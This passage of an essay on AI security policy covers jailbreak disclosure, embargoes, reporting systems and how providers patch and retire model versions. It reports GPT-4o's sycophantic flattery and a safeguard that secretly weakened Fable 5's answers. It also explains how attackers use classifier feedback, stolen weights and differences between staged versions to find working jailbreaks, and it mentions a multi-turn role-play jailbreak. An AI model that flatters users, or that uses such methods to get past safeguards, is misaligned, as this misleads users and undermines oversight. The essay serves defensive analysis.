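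Anthropic accepts deadlines of this kind when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a target of publishing details of the most serious flaws after 30 days and the rest after 45, though a patch or a compelling security reason can change the date. The biology bounty sets no date after which a finder may publish a jailbreak in Claude. Jailbreaks are harder to fix completely than software flaws, which would justify a longer embargo better than a permanent one.

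Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something close to the older system. NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They could also notify governments and other affected providers. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. Anthropic and OpenAI now run their biology bounties continuously, which meets part of this proposal.

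Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports and verify who sent them. It would notify all affected providers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a single embargo. The providers would fund the rewards, and finders could publish under their own names once the embargo ended.

Setting one embargo for several providers would be difficult because one may need a week to retrain a classifier while another needs months to redesign its safeguards. If the embargo lasts until the slowest provider is ready, that provider has little reason to hurry. If it ends on a fixed date, attackers may learn about a technique that still works on some models. Waiting for the makers of downloadable models would be pointless, since they can't fix the copies that people already have.

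A clearinghouse would also create risks. Every additional recipient could leak the jailbreak, and a collection of working jailbreaks for all the leading models would attract thieves. The clearinghouse would need to delete or tightly restrict the full prompts once the affected providers had them.

Software flaws are published partly so that users know to install a patch. This reason matters less for jailbreaks, because people who use a model on the provider's servers usually have nothing to install. Other providers need the details but can receive them privately. The public mainly needs enough information to judge how well the provider responded, which doesn't require publishing the jailbreak prompt.

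### FLARE-AI

Researchers had been calling for a shared reporting system for several years. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed adapting the disclosure process used for software to the wider range of flaws in AI. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) announced a paper by 34 authors that called for common reporting standards and better protection for researchers.

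Several of the same people then built a reporting system, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI flaw researchers didn't know about the available channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The number of questions ranged from 7 on one OpenAI form to 53 on a form from MITRE, a US research organisation.

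FLARE-AI is a free web form that produces one standard report for many recipients. It has six required questions and up to 30 in total, showing only those relevant to the case. The sender can download the report or send it to developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and databases of AI incidents. Without a tool like this, reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

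A standard form could also improve the reports. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached it through an app, an API or another company's product. Most existing systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. If a report omits the version, a provider running several snapshots may test the wrong one and conclude that the jailbreak doesn't work.

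Even a complete report can be hard to confirm, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Google says its staff can't always tell whether a report is wrong or describes something that happens once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, they would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95).

FLARE-AI can send reports directly into CERT/CC's system. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC experts will review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can publish a note and assign a CVE identifier, the standard reference number for a software vulnerability. A shared number would help providers and customers confirm that they are discussing the same jailbreak.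 Someone would still have to decide when a reworded jailbreak needs a new number, a problem much like Google's with duplicates.

FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can't release a finder from an NDA or make a provider respond. Finders shouldn't send a working jailbreak to an incident database before the affected providers have fixed it, because these databases generally exist to publish what they collect.

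### Kerckhoffs's principle and learned classifiers

Providers also have to decide how much to reveal about their defences. Cryptographers have a rule for this. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, and users should be able to change it easily. The enemy will probably learn the design through theft or study, and replacing a cipher system is slow.

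Kerckhoffs's principle is good advice for providers in one respect. They should assume that attackers know the general design of their safeguards, because employees change jobs and researchers publish similar ideas. A defence that would stop working once attackers knew its general design is a poor one anyway. Anthropic has published the design of its classifiers.

But a learned classifier has nothing that works quite like a key. A wrong guess at a good cipher's key tells the attacker almost nothing about the right one, even if the guess is nearly correct. Each attempt against a classifier, however, shows the attacker whether a particular text gets through. Some dangerous texts will always get through, and the attacker can use this feedback to look for them.

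Suppose an attacker can disguise a request at 100 different strengths. A stronger disguise is more likely to get past the classifier but makes the model's answer worse, so the attacker wants the weakest disguise that works. The attacker starts at the middle strength, then tries a weaker one if it gets through or a stronger one if it doesn't. Halving the range each time finds the right strength in at most seven attempts, since 2^7 = 128. An attacker who couldn't tell when the classifier had acted would need far longer. Real disguises vary in many more ways, but automated attacks benefit from the same kind of feedback.

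Attackers would gain even more from a copy of the classifier's weights. They could then make millions of attempts on their own computers, where the provider couldn't see them or close their accounts. The provider could retrain the classifier after a theft, but that would help less than replacing a stolen cipher key, which makes the old key useless for future messages. A new classifier trained on much the same data will probably repeat many of the old one's mistakes.

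A visible block gives attackers feedback, but honest users need that feedback too. If they know why they got no answer, or why a weaker model answered, they can reword the question, complain or use another model. Their complaints also help the provider find false positives.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it tried a safeguard that users couldn't see. If the system detected a request about developing the most advanced language models, it made Fable 5's help less effective without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this policy in the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. Users could, however, see when a cybersecurity or biology request went to a weaker model.

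Many users objected, and Anthropic changed the policy within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology for making the "wrong tradeoff". Anthropic said these requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and API customers would receive a reason for each refusal. The government's order took Fable 5 offline the next day, so most users probably didn't see the change until July.

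Anthropic explained that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be robust, which takes time. It could aim an invisible safeguard at a narrower set of requests, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. This reasoning makes sense up to a point, because a provider needs a smaller safety margin if attackers can't easily find out how much they need to disguise their requests.

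But a false positive does more harm if the user doesn't know about it. Suppose a student asks for help with a small training experiment and the classifier mistakes it for work on an advanced model. If the system blocks the request, the student can look for help elsewhere, but if it secretly weakens its answer, the student may waste a week and wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work. The student also won't report the mistake, so Anthropic would have had trouble checking that false positives were as rare as it expected. And users who know that the system sometimes does this have reason to distrust any poor answer.

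The limits might not have stayed hidden from the people they targeted, either. A company that can build an advanced language model can also test Fable 5 on problems it has already solved and compare the results with other models' results. Secrecy would have worked best against less skilled users, who were probably the least able to build such a model.

Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should stop restricting this kind of request altogether. People can argue about that more easily now that they can see which requests the system restricts.

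A provider can also keep its detection secret by monitoring conversations offline and closing an account days later. The attacker then can't easily tell which of several hundred prompts caused the ban, and honest users still get normal answers. But attackers get normal answers too, so this works best where a single answer does little harm.

### What a provider can safely publish

A provider risks little by publishing its blocking policy. Anthropic lists what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block, such as writing malware, and what they should allow, such as debugging and analysing logs. An attacker could learn most of this from a few blocked requests, and a security team can use the list to decide whether the model suits its work.

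Other details differ in how much they help attackers and in who else needs them:

| Detail | Who needs it | Help to attackers | When to release it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the policy forbids | Users and customers | Very little | At any time |
| A jailbreak's severity and the dates of the report and the fix | Customers, researchers, governments | Very little once the fix works | After the fix |
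| How well the fix works on the original attack and on variants | Customers and researchers | Some, if the results are poor | After the fix |
| The general type of technique | Other providers and researchers | Some, if variants still work | After affected providers have had time to respond |
| Full prompts and dangerous answers | Affected providers and trusted testers | A great deal | Privately |
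| Classifier weights, exact scores and thresholds | The provider's staff and a few trusted testers | A great deal | Privately |

Even less sensitive details can help attackers if the provider publishes them too early. If it announces that a named model has a critical jailbreak and no fix, attackers know where to look. The provider can avoid this by waiting until the jailbreak is fixed and then publishing the dates of both the report and the fix, so outsiders can still work out how long the repair took. Anyone can compare what the system blocks before and after the fix, which may reveal something about the attack, but keeping the date secret wouldn't prevent that.

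If a provider publishes only the jailbreaks it has fixed, its record will look better than it should, because those it never fixes won't appear. It could correct this by also publishing how many reported jailbreaks remain open and how old the oldest one is, without naming the models or the subjects. An outside body would have to check the count, since the provider could otherwise lower it by deciding that a report wasn't a jailbreak.

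## GPT-5.6 Sol and other staged releases

A provider can release a new model to a small group first, which is safer because everyone else keeps using an older model and can't misuse the new abilities. It can release a jailbreak patch the same way, but a slow rollout can then be more dangerous because people waiting for the patch can still use the jailbreak.

### A two-week preview

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026 and to the public on 9 July. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the US government had asked for the limited start and knew who the partners were. Claude Fable 5 was still offline at the time. OpenAI agreed but argued against making such a process the norm, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

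Under President Trump's voluntary scheme, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's preview lasted 13 days. The government reportedly approved the wider launch, according to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *OpenAI to launch powerful new GPT-5.6 model publicly on July 9* (2026).

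OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview how often its safeguards blocked or delayed legitimate work. This was a concern because Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Trusted partners are good at finding these errors because they use the model for real work and report interruptions. They are much less likely to find jailbreaks, since few of them have reason to attack the system.

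OpenAI used its own tests and hired attackers to look for jailbreaks. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts the computing time for automated attacks at more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics chip, or about 80 years. The attacks had to get past several layers of safeguards. Classifiers monitor Sol's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer while a second check determines whether it is harmful. A fast classifier also flags conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower reasoning model then checks the answers against a list of forbidden kinds of help.

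OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it succeeded on none. That is a good result, but it covers only one attack, which OpenAI had already seen and was trying to stop.

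### What the UK institute found

Four private testing firms began attacking Sol on 3 June and continued for more than a month. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the public launch. The UK AI Security Institute also reported jailbreaks over several rounds of testing, and OpenAI changed the system in response.

The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks. Some jailbreaks kept working through long autonomous tasks, such as looking for software flaws and developing exploits for them.

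These were the jailbreaks that OpenAI most wanted to prevent. Its safeguards are based on the assumption that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that an attacker who needs a new trick for each one will soon give up. OpenAI therefore worries less about jailbreaks that work on a single task than about those that keep working throughout a long task, because they spare the attacker from having to find new tricks.

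OpenAI points out that the institute had help no real attacker would get. Its testers could read the reasoning of the model that checks answers, had the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. The private firms had similar access. This access makes jailbreaks easier to find, because a tester who can read why the checker objected doesn't have to guess what to change. An outsider would probably need longer than "within hours".

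But once someone has found a jailbreak, others can use it without special access. Even if an outsider takes three weeks to find one that the institute would have found in an afternoon, everyone the outsider shares it with can use it at once. Real attackers also have advantages the institute lacked, chiefly that there are many more of them and they can keep trying for months after launch. OpenAI could measure how much the extra access matters by giving two equally skilled teams the same system, one with the institute's access and one with only a customer's. The extra access explains some of the institute's speed, but without such a test nobody can say how much.

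### Whether anyone checked the fixes

By launch, OpenAI had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that the institute reported. OpenAI doesn't describe the individual changes or say that the institute confirmed the last of them. The institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

The earlier fixes did get a kind of outside check, because each new round tested a system that OpenAI had just repaired, and the institute broke it every time. OpenAI may well have closed each reported jailbreak, but skilled testers still found another. Peng and colleagues measured the same weakness against variants in their experiment.

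Something similar had happened after the institute jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute couldn't verify OpenAI's final fix because of a configuration problem. So for two models in a row, the public had only OpenAI's word that the final patches worked. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers an outside test of Sol's biology safeguards after the limited release, but the jailbreaks in question were for hacking.

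OpenAI's own measurements show no broad improvement during the preview. OpenAI tests what share of the dangerous cases in a deliberately difficult collection its monitoring system flags. For cybersecurity, the share was 81.6% in the card published with the June preview and 80.6% in July, so the system missed about one in five of these cases both times. For biology, the share stayed at 94.8%. The collection contains many borderline requests and may contain few jailbreaks, so the patches could have worked without affecting these numbers.

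The July card's chapter on safeguards has sections on the private firms and the UK institute, placed between OpenAI's automated attacks and its handling of suspicious accounts. The June card's chapter lacks them. If the institute had already found some of its jailbreaks by 26 June, the preview partners would have benefited from knowing, because they were deciding how far to trust the model with their own systems.

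Testers' limited time also restricts how much they can check. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes an estimate that independent evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes have as little as five days. Sol's private testers had about five weeks. Five days is enough for a team that finds jailbreaks within hours, but the provider may need longer to fix them. Anthropic usually allows one to ten days for a single classifier fix, so a five-day window may end before testers can try even the first repair.

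OpenAI promised to keep testing after launch and has a rapid-response team that reproduces each new jailbreak, decides how urgent it is, fixes it and adds it to the company's regular tests. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said at launch that people would discover new jailbreaks. The preview had limited how many people could look for them during the first 13 days, and after that the model's safety depended on how quickly OpenAI could patch it.

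### GPT-6 Astra and restricted functions

In September OpenAI relied more on restricting what users could do with a model than on delaying its release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework and one level above Sol. Astra still began to reach selected organisations on 3 September, and the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), promised paying ChatGPT users access within days.

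The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the full cyber abilities. The company plans to widen that group and loosen the cyber safeguards for its members through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals. Some sensitive work with Sol was likewise open only to verified defenders, but the general public also couldn't use Sol at all for two weeks.

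The two kinds of restriction fail in different ways. During Sol's preview, an attacker without an account would have had to steal a partner's login or persuade a partner to help before a jailbreak was any use. Members of the public can already talk to Astra, which refuses restricted requests, and a jailbreak can get around those refusals. If Astra's public and restricted versions share the same weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, a universal jailbreak could give the public much of what OpenAI reserves for its testers. Restricting functions lets far more people benefit from the model early, but it works only as well as the safeguards that enforce it.

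### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best public record of a provider staging a change to a model already in use comes from OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had to withdraw the update within days because it made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The episode involved no jailbreak, but a provider that patches one can make the same mistakes.

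The update went through four kinds of test, as OpenAI describes them:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Expert staff talked to the model at length. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody flagged sycophancy explicitly.
- Safety tests looked mainly for harm by malicious users and for bad answers in situations such as a health crisis. Failing these could block a launch.
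- In the trial on a small share of users, OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The results seemed to favour the update.

None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The user trial was especially unlikely to reveal it because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which people often give to flattering answers. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the update's training, so it was judging the model partly by the same kind of signal that had helped to cause the fault. A larger trial group would have made the result more precise but no less misleading.

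A trial of a jailbreak patch could mislead a provider in much the same way. If attackers make 450 attempts a day across the service and the provider applies the patch to a random 1% of requests, the trial group will include four or five attempts a day, too few to show whether the patch works. Users' ratings won't show it either. The provider has to rely on testers who attack the patch directly to learn whether it works, and use the trial to count the harmless requests it blocks.

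OpenAI's 24-hour rollback reached free users by Tuesday 29 April and was due to reach paying users later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Users had the faulty model for about four days after its rollout finished. OpenAI spent at least half of that time discovering that something was wrong, so a test for this fault would have helped more than a faster rollback.

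Afterwards OpenAI decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even if the only evidence was its testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates, since it had not proactively announced this one. A trial open to any volunteer would be a poor idea for a jailbreak patch, because attackers could join and study the new defence before most users had it.

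### How many requests a trial needs

Suppose a classifier blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, and a patched version blocks 0.7%. A provider that tests the patch on a trial group has to distinguish this increase from random variation. In 1,000 harmless requests, the old classifier would block five on average and the new one seven, and a difference of two could easily appear or disappear by chance.

A standard formula gives the number of requests needed in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates:

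n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the provider an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. With rates of 0.005 and 0.007, n is about 23,400. In samples of that size, the provider should expect 117 wrongful blocks under the old classifier and 164 under the new one. The difference of 47 is 2.8 times its typical random variation of about 17. Staff would have to read all the blocked requests to decide which were harmless, but a few hundred are manageable.

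For a service with 10 million requests a day, a trial on 1% of traffic reaches 23,400 requests in less than six hours. If attackers make 450 jailbreak attempts a day, roughly 100 reach the unpatched model in that time. A more cautious trial on 0.1% of traffic takes 56 hours and lets about 1,050 through to the unpatched model. Giving everyone the patch immediately would stop most of these attempts. But if the false positive rate rose to 0.7%, it would also wrongly block about 20,000 more requests a day. Six hours is a reasonable wait for a minor jailbreak but may be too long for one that yields help with a biological weapon.

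The real trial would probably need to be larger. The formula treats requests as independent, but someone whose work resembles a forbidden subject may send fifty similar requests in an afternoon and have each one blocked. Six hours of traffic also comes mostly from regions where it is daytime.

Checking the effect on a small group takes far longer. If one harmless request in a thousand comes from a biologist, a trial on 1% of traffic includes only 100 such requests a day. The provider would need 234 days to detect the same rise among biologists alone. Collecting biology questions beforehand and testing the new classifier on them would work much better.

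A provider can also test a change on old conversations. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each and graded the results automatically. The test predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% of answers to 0.07%. The relative rise is the same as in the example, but the rates are ten times lower, so the formula requires ten times as many answers, about 235,000 from each model. Collecting these from stored conversations exposes no live user to the change. Testing a classifier that reads only the user's text is even easier, because the provider can run it on the stored requests without generating new answers.

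For an urgent patch, the provider could reverse the usual shadow deployment by giving everyone the new classifier and running the old one in the background. Staff would read the requests that only the new classifier blocks. In the example, these would be about 20 of every 10,000 requests, and the service receives 10,000 requests in a minute and a half. The provider would soon know roughly how much harm the patch was doing, and the jailbreak would already be blocked. If the patch was too strict, the provider could adjust its threshold or let verified users bypass it while training a better one.

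### When a patch reveals the flaw

Another reason for software companies to avoid slow rollouts is that attackers can learn about a flaw from the patch that fixes it. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues showed that a computer could do much of this work. Their system compared a program before and after a patch. Patches often add a check that rejects certain inputs, so the system looked for the new check and worked out which inputs would fail it. Those inputs were candidates for attacking unpatched copies of the program.

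The method produced working exploits for five Microsoft programs from patches delivered through Windows Update. Because Windows Update delivered each patch to users at different times, someone who received it early could use it to attack people still waiting for it. Brumley and colleagues suggested sending everyone the patch in encrypted form, then releasing the key to all of them at once. Attackers would be unable to study the patch until the key came out, when everyone could install it.

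An attacker can't do this directly to a model on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers. Brumley's system had both versions of the program and could trace exactly what had changed, whereas a customer sees only requests and answers. But during a staged rollout the old and new versions are both in use, so an attacker with access to both can look for requests that one accepts and the other blocks. A consistent difference is a hint about what the provider has just patched.

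The hint is much weaker than a change in a program's code. Both versions treat most requests the same way, so an attacker who doesn't know what the jailbreak looks like could send thousands without finding a difference. Answers also vary between attempts, which produces false leads. The provider sees every request and may notice an account that keeps sending suspicious ones. A good patch covers many variants of an attack, so a difference may show that a family of prompts has become harder to use without revealing which one worked best.

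The comparison helps most if the attacker already knows roughly what to look for, perhaps from an announcement that names the type of technique. It would also help someone with an old jailbreak find out whether it still works on any version. If it does, they can use the unchanged version without having to reconstruct anything.

Different versions of a model can remain in use after a rollout ends. When OpenAI put new versions of Sol and the smaller Luna into ChatGPT in August 2026, users of ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex stayed on the July versions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. OpenAI says the August versions have the same set of safeguards, so the split didn't leave some users with a patched model and others with an unpatched one. But if each version needs its own classifiers for internal activity, as each model does, a patch to those classifiers could reach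 one product before another.

The comparison with software is much closer for weights that anyone can download. An attacker can keep both the old and the corrected model and test them against each other as often as they like without being monitored.

A provider that runs its own servers can get most of the benefit of Brumley's encrypted patches without encryption. It can test the new classifier privately, on stored conversations and in the background of live traffic, then switch it on for every product and version at once. This suits a jailbreak that a researcher has reported in confidence, because few attackers know the technique and the provider has some time to test. If the jailbreak is already public, the patch has no secret left to reveal, and the main danger of a staged rollout is that the jailbreak keeps working for everyone who hasn't received the patch.

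## Claude Opus 4.6: old versions that stay in service

A provider can put a new classifier in front of every version of a model at once, but a fix in the weights protects only the versions trained with it. In August 2026, several older Claude models still produced sexually explicit text, which Anthropic forbids, in response to a jailbreak that newer models resisted.

### The tests of August 2026

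Begeek's *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 complied with ten out of ten direct requests for explicit sexual content. The testers used no trick to get past a refusal, so these requests were not strictly jailbreaks. Ten requests are a small sample, but this result would be unlikely if the model complied with fewer than three quarters of such requests (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

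An independent researcher in the United Kingdom had also developed a real jailbreak, a role-play over several turns that gradually weakens the model's refusals. It worked in five separate tests. In a differently designed scenario, the model refused at first, then complied after the tester applied the method. According to Begeek, the other affected models still available are Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, while versions from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 resisted.

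People were using these older models heavily. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, handled about 1.17 million requests to Opus 4.6 on one day in August and 5 million to Haiku 4.5 on its busiest day that month. Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds also offered two of the three models.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives Opus 3's retirement date as 5 January 2026, seven months before the tests. If Opus 3 was still reachable through Anthropic's API in August, as Begeek says, then its weaknesses remained in service after it was retired. Anthropic hopes to make more of its past models publicly available again at some point, and each would presumably have the same refusal training as before.

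Anthropic had explained in July that forbidden content lies on a spectrum from benign to harmful, and that it sometimes responds to the least serious cases only with closer monitoring. It also argued that such failures don't mean there are similar gaps in far more dangerous subjects, such as hacking and biology. According to its own research, sexual and romantic uses make up less than 0.1% of conversations.

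The argument about other subjects is fair for versions that run behind separate classifiers for those subjects, but weaker for versions that rely on refusal training alone, because a method that wears down refusals on one subject may well work on another. The spectrum is also a reasonable way to set priorities. Explicit stories are easy to find elsewhere, so a jailbreak that produces them would score about zero for capability gain if the severity scales for hacking covered it.

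But capability gain is a poor measure of the harm that worried the researcher, who feared that children and teenagers would use the method. A story can harm a child even if thousands like it are already online. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18 but knows that some are younger because they tell the model. In a 2025 Pew survey, 3% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used Claude. Colorado has passed a law requiring operators of conversational AI to estimate users' ages and to prevent explicit content when they know that a user is a minor. Begeek suggests that an easy jailbreak could make it harder for a company to argue that it had taken all technically feasible measures.

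The researcher reported the problem through Anthropic's bug bounty and by email to its user safety team, and reportedly received only automatic replies. Anthropic may have considered the report a low priority, but a short answer would have taken very little effort.

### Why old versions stay on sale

Businesses keep using old versions mainly because a new one can break working software. According to news.baeke.info (2026), a replacement model may format its answers differently, write longer and more hedged summaries, leave out data fields that a program expects, or call tools in a different order. These changes may not cause crashes or raise the error rate, so the business's users are often the first to notice them. Careful businesses therefore rerun their tests before switching.

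Some customers want to switch to a newer model but can't. On AWS re:Post, Amazon's forum for cloud customers, one user wrote that their company could not call any Claude model newer than Opus 4.6, although Amazon's system listed the newer ones as available. This is one user's complaint, but it shows why a provider can't assume that everyone on an old version is there by choice.

Customers need time to switch models, so providers promise notice before retiring one. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, and it gave exactly 60 for Claude Opus 4.5, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. It also gives each model an earliest expected retirement date. For Opus 4.6 this is 5 February 2027, 165 days after Begeek's report. Haiku 4.5's date passed in October, and by the end of November Anthropic had not announced its retirement.

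OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and three months for specialised variants and image models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or legal compliance. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 without stating a reason on its schedule, and a user of the OpenAI Developer Community complained that this was less than required.

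Microsoft normally limits a model to existing customers 12 months after launch and sets its retirement date at 18 months. It reserves the right to retire a model on shorter notice in an emergency, if the model has security or compliance problems. Anthropic's policy lists no such exception, but the shutdown of Fable 5 in June showed that the company can withdraw a model within hours when it has to.

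Resellers complicate all of this because some run their own schedules. Anthropic's dates cover its own API and Microsoft Foundry, for example, but not Amazon Bedrock, where AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* sets the dates for models launched before September 2026. The gap can be long:

| Model | Retired by Anthropic | Last scheduled day on Bedrock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 |
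| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 |

Sonnet 3 stayed available on Bedrock for 16 months longer than on Anthropic's own service, though by the end only in Canada. In autumn 2026, AWS had not set an end date for Opus 4.6 on Bedrock. AWS usually gives six months' notice, so the model will probably still be available there in spring 2027, but it gave only about five weeks for some of the oldest Claude models in certain regions.

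Other resellers stop offering models before the developer does. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement* lists 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic expects to keep available until at least summer 2027. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1's retirement for October 2026, three months before OpenAI's date.

Amazon's newer agreements may reduce the problem. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's retirement terms on Bedrock, including the exceptions for safety and compliance. Amazon's usual notice period therefore wouldn't keep the model in service if OpenAI had to withdraw it quickly.

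### Four ways to deal with an old version

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models on its schedule and still ran two more that it had marked for retirement. A company that keeps old versions in service has four main ways to respond when it finds that a jailbreak works on one of them.

The company can retrain the old snapshot. Programmers would call this back-porting, which means adapting a fix made for the newest version to an earlier one. The old model has different weights, so the company can't copy the change across and has to retrain it separately and repeat all the tests. Opus 4.6 would be a delicate case because, according to Anthropic, at launch it wrongly refused harmless requests less often than any other recent Claude model. Training it to refuse more could easily raise that rate.

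Back-porting also gets harder with every version in service. If each attempt had an independent 95% chance of working, the chance of fixing all 18 models on the first try would be about 40% (0.95^18). Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind an existing name, so it would have to publish each repaired model under a new name. Customers would still need to switch, though a repaired Opus 4.6 would probably be easier to adopt than a completely new model.

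A classifier shared by all versions avoids the need to switch versions. This is the best choice for a dangerous subject, where the company can have a fix running in days. For sexual content, the classifier's mistakes would probably affect novelists, doctors and sex education teachers.

Wrongly blocking harmless requests is harder to justify when misuse is rare. If a classifier wrongly blocked 0.05% of the 1.17 million requests that OpenRouter sent to Opus 4.6 in a day, it would block 585 harmless requests. If less than 0.1% of requests were sexual or romantic, the classifier would have fewer than 1,170 to catch, so it would block at least one harmless request for every two it was meant to stop. Anthropic could reasonably decide that stopping explicit stories doesn't justify that many mistakes, but that stopping help with pathogens easily does.

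Running a classifier on another company's cloud also requires that company's cooperation, as does any monitoring behind it. If Bedrock customers opt into data retention for Fable 5, Anthropic can look for patterns of misuse that a single exchange wouldn't reveal, but their data then leaves AWS's security boundary. A bank or hospital may find that unacceptable.

Moving an alias to a patched snapshot is the easiest option and protects everyone who calls that name at once, but those customers get an unexpected change of model. It does little against a jailbreak, because an attacker can keep calling the old snapshot by its exact name. It mostly helps people who might come across forbidden content by accident. Anthropic couldn't use this option for Opus 4.6, because that model's undated name is itself the name of a fixed snapshot.

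The last option is to retire the version, which stops the jailbreak on it completely if every reseller retires it too. This also frees computers for newer models, which is Anthropic's stated reason for retiring models. But customers have to migrate, and researchers lose a model they may be comparing with others. Some users also become attached to a particular version. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a passionate movement to save GPT-4o, which one critic considered evidence of how well the model had learned to please people.

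Retirement doesn't always end access. OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep running a model after its shutdown date, and Amazon lets customers arrange continued access privately with the model's developer. These exceptions matter less for jailbreaks because few people can use them and the provider knows who those people are.

A company can also close an old version to new customers while existing ones finish migrating. On Bedrock, new customers can't start using a model once Amazon has scheduled its end, and existing ones may lose access after 15 days without using it. An attacker who reads about the jailbreak would then need to find a customer who still had access. The company can also raise the price. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, costs $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in Bedrock's extended period, according to the blog Barking Iguana.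 OpenAI launched the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol at a third of that. High prices encourage businesses to switch to newer models, but they barely deter someone who needs only a few answers.

For Opus 4.6, closing the model to new customers and monitoring existing ones until February would probably have been enough. If the same jailbreak had gotten the model to help with a biological weapon, waiting 165 days would have been indefensible, and Anthropic would have needed a shared classifier within days.

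### One unpatched version is enough

Suppose a provider discovers a jailbreak that works on three versions of its model. It retrains the newest, puts a classifier in front of the middle one and retires the oldest. A reseller also offers the middle version but runs its own filters and hasn't yet installed the new classifier.

| Version | Where it runs | Fix | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
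| Newest | Provider's API | Retrained weights | 1% |
| Newest | Reseller's cloud | Retrained weights | 1% |
| Middle | Provider's API | New classifier | 1% |
| Middle | Reseller's cloud | None | 90% |
| Oldest | Nowhere | Retired | None |

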